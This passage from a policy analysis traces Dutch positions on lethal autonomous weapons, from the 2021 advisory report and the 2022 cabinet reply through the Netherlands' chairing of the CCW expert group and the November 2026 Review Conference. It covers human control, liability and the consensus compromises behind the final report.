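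The AIV and CAVV disagreed with the International Committee of the Red Cross, which in May 2021 had rejected any use of autonomous weapons against people. They thought that semi-autonomous weapons under meaningful human control could lawfully be used against combatants, and against civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, where the risk to other civilians was minimal. They ruled out attacks on anyone else, including suspected war criminals. The Dutch delegation in Geneva had taken a similar position in September 2021. Along with France and Switzerland, it disputed that it was legally feasible to limit autonomous weapons to objects, and to targets that are military by nature.

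This argument deals with the danger to bystanders, but the law also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, even in an empty desert. The advisers mentioned that the SGR-A1 can recognise when someone drops his weapon and raises his hands, but a wounded soldier may be unable to do either.

### Liability and a new treaty

In 2015 the advisers denied that there was an accountability gap. In 2021 they thought it quite possible that nobody would be legally liable for the harm an autonomous weapon caused, because everyone involved might have done their job properly. An operator is not criminally liable for a malfunction he could not foresee, and a developer works far from the battlefield.

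They therefore suggested strict liability for states, especially for technical defects and design flaws. A state would have to pay for damage even if it had taken every precaution and broken no rule. States already accept this for some activities in space. Victims would not need to prove intent, states can afford to compensate them, and governments would have a reason to demand better weapons. But a state would owe nothing for harm caused by a lawful attack on a military target. Victims might therefore have to show that a weapon had malfunctioned, and the forces that used it would usually hold the evidence.

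Strict liability would require a new treaty. Boutin had warned that this would be difficult, and advised states to put existing law into practice, with the help of interpretative guidance, before seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons. The advisers wanted states to do both. They proposed an additional protocol to the CCW or to the Geneva Conventions, which could contain the ban, requirements for human control at each stage and rules on liability. Meanwhile, states could share their experience with Article 36 reviews, draw up codes of conduct for governments and companies, and write the interpretative guide the advisers had already recommended in 2015. The advisers feared that private companies would set the standards if states did not.

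### The case for investing

The advisers also wanted the Netherlands to develop, buy and use more semi-autonomous weapons. People react too slowly to stop a hypersonic missile, and machines can take over dangerous work such as mine clearance. Other countries were investing heavily. Russia wanted a third of its combat power to be semi-autonomous by 2030, and armed drones had given Azerbaijan a decisive advantage in 2020. The advisers recommended joint development with NATO and EU partners, and recommended screening exports and investments to keep sensitive technology from countries such as China and Russia. They also wanted the artificial intelligence in Dutch weapons to be explainable, so that users can understand how it reaches its results.

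Some of the evidence in the 2021 advice concerned remote control, not autonomy. For example, the advice cited more than 8,000 American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan, but also noted that people fly the Reaper, a large American drone, from a distance. It acknowledged that the weapons it recommended carried risks, including that governments might go to war more readily if their own soldiers were in less danger. Investing in these weapons also gives a government an interest in how states define the banned ones, as the cabinet's reply soon showed.

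### The cabinet's reply

In its reply of 17 June, the Dutch government (2022) divided the states in the international debate into four groups:

- States that consider existing law sufficient and want no further measures.
- States that want to clarify existing law but are not ready to support a ban or new obligations.
- States that want to ban some weapons, such as fully autonomous ones, and set obligations for the others.
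- States that want to ban a large number of autonomous weapons and set far-reaching obligations for the others.

The Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted only clarification. Foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra and defence minister Kajsa Ollongren now accepted the recommendation of a ban in full, along with the call for international regulation of semi-autonomous weapons. This moved the Netherlands into the group of states that support combining a ban with obligations.

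They wanted a ban that was neither so broad that it covered existing systems important to national security, such as the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, nor so narrow that it had little effect. To be effective, it also needed the support of the states developing autonomous weapons. Dutch forces had to remain free to study fully autonomous weapons with their allies, since opponents might use them.

The Goalkeeper and the Patriot are at level 4 on the advisers' scale when an operator supervises them, so a ban on level 5 would not cover them. But the operator may react too late, as the advisers had noted in 2015. The criteria give a better reason to leave these systems out of the ban, at least for the Goalkeeper. They fit the Patriot less well because it can also shoot down aircraft with people on board.

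The ministers kept meaningful human control as the basis for regulation but did not adopt a definition of it. They called the advisers' criteria good starting points and said that the control required would differ between situations. They saw control as the means of preserving human judgement in the use of a weapon. A ban had to preserve that judgement, in their view, because humanitarian law places its duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks.

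In 2015 the advisers had preferred the term "control" to "judgment". The shift towards judgment in 2021 makes it easier to find common ground with the United States, but it also makes the ban easier to comply with. A commander who studies an area and then launches a Harpy has used judgment, even if nobody can stop the attack afterwards.

The ministers only partly accepted the recommendation on weapon reviews. They would encourage other states to carry out Article 36 reviews and share the results where possible, but refused to support compulsory publication in full, citing state security and commercial confidentiality. They also wanted each state to decide whether to put the duty to review weapons into national law. They promised to explore a statutory basis for the AIRCW, the Dutch defence ministry's review committee. They rejected the advisers' proposal that the committee coordinate talks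 with companies and research institutes, because this would blur its task of giving legal advice.

The government agreed with the advice on explainable artificial intelligence, common NATO standards and agreements with industry, and promised to look further into state liability. It largely accepted joint development with allies, but did not want to depend entirely on another country for certain technologies. In discussing joint development, it cited the European Defence Fund's rule against financing lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and attacking human targets. The Dutch advisers had been most willing to do without human control at that stage.

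Finally, the ministers promised to request an update of the advice at the next key moment. It is unclear whether the government has done so. In December 2025 the Dutch government (2025) responded to an AIV report on artificial intelligence in foreign policy, but that was separate advice. In September 2026 the lower house's defence committee asked how the cabinet deals with the risks of unmanned systems, and the ministers answered in the Dutch government's *Risico's en regulering van onbemenste systemen en AI* (2026). A key moment came on 21 November 2026, when 128 countries agreed in Geneva to work for the next two years on international rules, according to Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026).

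## Dutch diplomacy in Geneva and New York, 2022 to 2026

From 2024 the Netherlands took part in the talks on autonomous weapons both as a state with its own policy and as chair of the GGE, which could adopt nothing without consensus. The Dutch policy, which the government had adopted in June 2022, combined a ban with regulation. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, spoke in both roles. As chair he needed wording acceptable to Russia and the United States as well as to Austria and Brazil, so his drafts for the group are weak evidence of what his own government wanted.

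### The Netherlands as a state

The government's own statements in these years were less specific than its 2022 policy. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Working Paper* (2024), written for the CCW's annual meeting that November, described the GGE as a path towards a shared understanding of the weapons and "possible measures and regulations", but did not call for a ban or a treaty.

In October 2025, In den Bosch delivered the Kingdom of the Netherlands' statement on conventional weapons (*UNGA 1C80*) to the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. He recognised the "military necessity" of autonomous capabilities and said that states needed clear measures where existing law fell short. He did not say where the law fell short or whether the measures should be legally binding.

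The chairmanship may explain part of this caution, because a chair whose government campaigns for one result soon loses the trust of the states that oppose it. But the government also wanted some of these capabilities for its own forces. In its general statement to the same committee, the Kingdom of the Netherlands spoke of a "precarious balance", saying that national security required it to acquire certain capabilities and that it would do so in full compliance with international law.

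In that speech, In den Bosch also complained about the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, which had negotiated no new agreement in 30 years. He blamed states for trying to settle every issue before they started to negotiate.

### The resolutions with South Korea

The Netherlands ran a separate initiative in New York with South Korea. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted their resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain. A year later the Netherlands announced a follow-up and proposed a three-day informal exchange of views for 2026.

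This subject overlaps with the GGE's but is much broader, since it includes software that only plans supply routes or advises a commander. A commander who trusts a faulty list of targets can do great harm with ordinary artillery, and rules for autonomous weapons would not cover that. But a weapon can also be autonomous without using artificial intelligence, for example by attacking whatever matches a fixed signal. The Dutch wanted the exchange in New York to give states a shared starting point for later work, whereas the GGE had to agree on a text.

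### The mandate of 2023

The CCW's parties gave the GGE that task in November 2023, asking it to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. An instrument could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. States that wanted a treaty and states that did not could therefore work on the same text and argue about its legal force later.

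This was a considerable step for the Netherlands, which in 2016 had wanted the GGE only to discuss the subject. The group now had to draft a text, although it still had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its deadline was the Review Conference at the end of 2026, and the parties asked it to finish a year earlier if possible. It used the whole period and met formally for 30 days.

In den Bosch read the mandate narrowly. At the first session of 2026, he said he would leave all decisions about the next steps to the Review Conference, according to the United Nations transcript. When he opened the last session, he described the group's task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations, 2026).

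The year before, In den Bosch had explained why he preferred consensus. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to UN members in New York, he said he would rather take extra time and keep everybody on board than get a quick fix with little support among the militarily significant states. The CCW's parties include all the major military powers, and the consensus rule gave each of them a veto over the wording.

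### How the rolling text worked

In den Bosch gave the group a first draft in 2024 and kept revising it as delegations commented, so diplomats called it the rolling text. He described it as his "best guess" at what the elements could look like. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a revised definition on 3 September 2025 and further suggestions for it only a day later.

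The text had five parts, or "boxes":

1. A working definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which diplomats call a "characterization".
2. The application of international humanitarian law.
3. Prohibitions and regulations.
4. Further measures, such as testing, training, legal reviews and steps against bias.
5. Responsibility and accountability.

The CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still meets this definition if a person has set the parameters of the target beforehand.

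The Harpy, the radar-hunting aircraft from the Dutch advice, clearly meets this definition. The Goalkeeper and the Patriot probably do too, since they can carry out these tasks themselves while an operator watches. The AIV and CAVV had counted a weapon as autonomous only if nobody could stop the attack. In den Bosch named the treatment of existing defensive systems as one of the controversial points. The text did not ban everything it defined, so these systems could meet the definition without necessarily being banned.

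The word "identify" was more contentious. Human Rights Watch feared that states could use it to narrow the definition, for instance by arguing that a weapon merely reacts to heat or movement and never identifies anything. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that In den Bosch had restored the word and added a paragraph to address this concern, but that some observers thought the paragraph inadequate.

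The third box followed the two-tier approach. Human Rights Watch objected that its prohibitions largely repeated existing law. The same objection applies to the ban that the Dutch advisers proposed in 2021. When states disagree about what the law already forbids, such a ban can still help, but only if it defines the forbidden weapons more precisely than the general rules do.

The box also contained an exception that let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch told observers that he had taken this from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. They replied that he had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties. Whatever its origin, the exception suited Dutch policy, because the government had insisted in 2022 that its forces remain free to study fully autonomous weapons.

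The regulations were more concrete and included limits on the types of target, how long and over what area a weapon operates, and the number of attacks it can carry out by itself. Designers could build in a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or deactivate itself. The weapon was not to change the parameters of its mission without human judgement and control. Much of this resembles the criteria in the 2021 Dutch advice, and like the advisers, In den Bosch proposed no maximum time or area.

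### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

In den Bosch introduced this phrase in the May 2025 version. He explained that most delegations thought the necessary level of control depended on the circumstances. The group was also divided over whether people always had to control a weapon directly. He said that an operator who takes a device out of its box has "probably not" intervened.

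The older term, "meaningful human control", implies a minimum, because control can be too slight to be meaningful. Under "context-appropriate", the requirement varies with the situation and has no set minimum. A state could argue that an attack over an empty sea needs no human control while it is under way. The word "judgement" also suited the United States, which had preferred it to "control" since at least 2015. The Dutch cabinet could accept the new wording, having said in 2022 that the control required would differ between situations and that its purpose was to preserve human judgement.

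Not all supporters of stricter rules insisted on the old term. Human Rights Watch accepted either phrase, as long as states banned weapons that inherently lack such control. In January 2026 some observers wanted the text to state that people must always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions. Cuba still asked for meaningful human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. This would leave other states little basis for objecting to a weapon.

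### A basis for negotiation

On 5 September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states, 39 of them parties to the CCW. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), they called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument and said they were ready to start within the CCW. The group included Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Norway and Pakistan. The Netherlands was chairing the GGE and, as one would expect, did not join the statement.

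That autumn 156 states also backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

Support kept growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives three figures for early September 2026 that are easy to confuse:

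- 130 states had expressed general support for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons.
- 76 states wanted to negotiate an instrument on the basis of the GGE's text. Some of them had not said that it should be binding.
- 70 of those 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

The CCW decides by consensus, so the objectors mattered more than they would have in a body that votes, where 70 out of 128 would have been enough. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding instruments because they considered existing law sufficient. Russia later added that autonomous weapons had great advantages and could reduce the harm war does.

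Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted negotiations on the text but found it too weak. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published just before the last session, the ICRC praised the draft for capturing areas of agreement, but also wanted any future treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the others to targets that are military by nature. Those other weapons could then be used against a tank but not against a house that soldiers have occupied, even though attacking the house may be lawful. Human Rights Watch also wanted a ban on weapons that target people, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. The Dutch delegation and the Dutch advisers had both resisted such a ban in 2021.

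### What consensus cost in September 2026

The GGE adopted its non-binding report on 4 September 2026, the last day of its last session. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen called the report an important step in regulating these weapons and said that the Netherlands, as chair, had helped to shape it.

In den Bosch presented it the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference. He called the agreement on the elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Other delegations then described what the group had given up to reach that agreement.

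| Subject | What states had discussed or drafted | What happened in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Weapons and their effects should be predictable, reliable and traceable | The group removed these references |
| Changes during a mission | A person must authorise important changes to the mission or the targets | The group did not carry this over |
| Legal reviews | States should review a weapon again after modifying it | The group dropped this |
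| Prohibitions | Clear language, including on weapons with effects that nobody can anticipate or limit | The group weakened the language and mostly recalled general rules |
| Ethics | A role for ethical considerations | The group deleted it |

Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought in many of the changes at the last minute, but did not name those delegations. According to Automated Decision Research, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more by the morning of the final day, but this does not establish which delegations removed which text.

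In January 2026 observers complained that the passage on predictability was missing from the latest draft. Ireland said it was back in the version of 5 June but disappeared again in the final talks. Its removal matters particularly for the Dutch idea of control. The AIV and CAVV had argued that a commander can control a weapon by planning its use carefully before launch, and nobody can plan the use of a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. The final report partly makes up for this. According to In den Bosch, its measures against risk rest on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

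Delegations also disagreed about whether the two-tier approach had survived. France and Spain said it had, Cuba said the group had failed to reflect it, and Brazil thought the prohibitions had been diluted. The delegations were probably judging by different standards, since a text can have a section on prohibitions without prohibiting anything new.

Delegations also used different wording on control, now referring to "control and human judgment" without "context-appropriate". In this order, "human" clearly describes only the judgment. Italy's delegate added that people could exercise control and judgment directly or indirectly, which allows for control through planning, as in the wider loop of the 2015 advice.

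Some important elements remained in the text. The group had a common definition for the first time, which the United States praised along with the paragraphs on control and judgment. The ICRC welcomed the principle that states cannot transfer accountability to a machine. Norway pointed to the measures against bias. Türkiye, however, accepted the text only as "a technical reference", according to a United Nations transcript, and denied that its formulations were settled customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

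The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Most of the critics still thought the weakened text was good enough as a basis for negotiations, and Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Norway asked for a mandate to negotiate. The ICRC's delegate stressed that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

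Other states were in less of a hurry. India wanted the GGE to continue its deliberations. The United States wanted several more years, with subgroups for legal and technical questions, and noted that the group had not had time to agree on when states should review modified weapons. Russia also wanted a new mandate, but said that the group should remain a forum for discussion.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

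The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November under a Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. The Netherlands was not among them, although neutrality had become a weaker reason to hold back after the GGE finished its work in September.

Reuters reported that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some of its formal meetings. Negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning.

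The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be binding. By using that verb, they seem to have promised more than the discussions Russia had wanted, but less than the negotiations the seven countries had proposed. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to Russia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026, but In den Bosch had already called that deadline unrealistic in March.

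Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Campaigners said that technology could now overtake diplomacy.

In den Bosch had also warned in March that without agreement some countries might negotiate a treaty elsewhere. After the conference, some observers and former military officials said that states should be prepared to do so. Even some states that wanted a negotiating mandate had doubts. South Africa had warned in September that moving the talks out of the CCW would deepen divisions. Singapore, which had no objection to binding rules in principle, saw little use in a treaty without the states most able to build these weapons.
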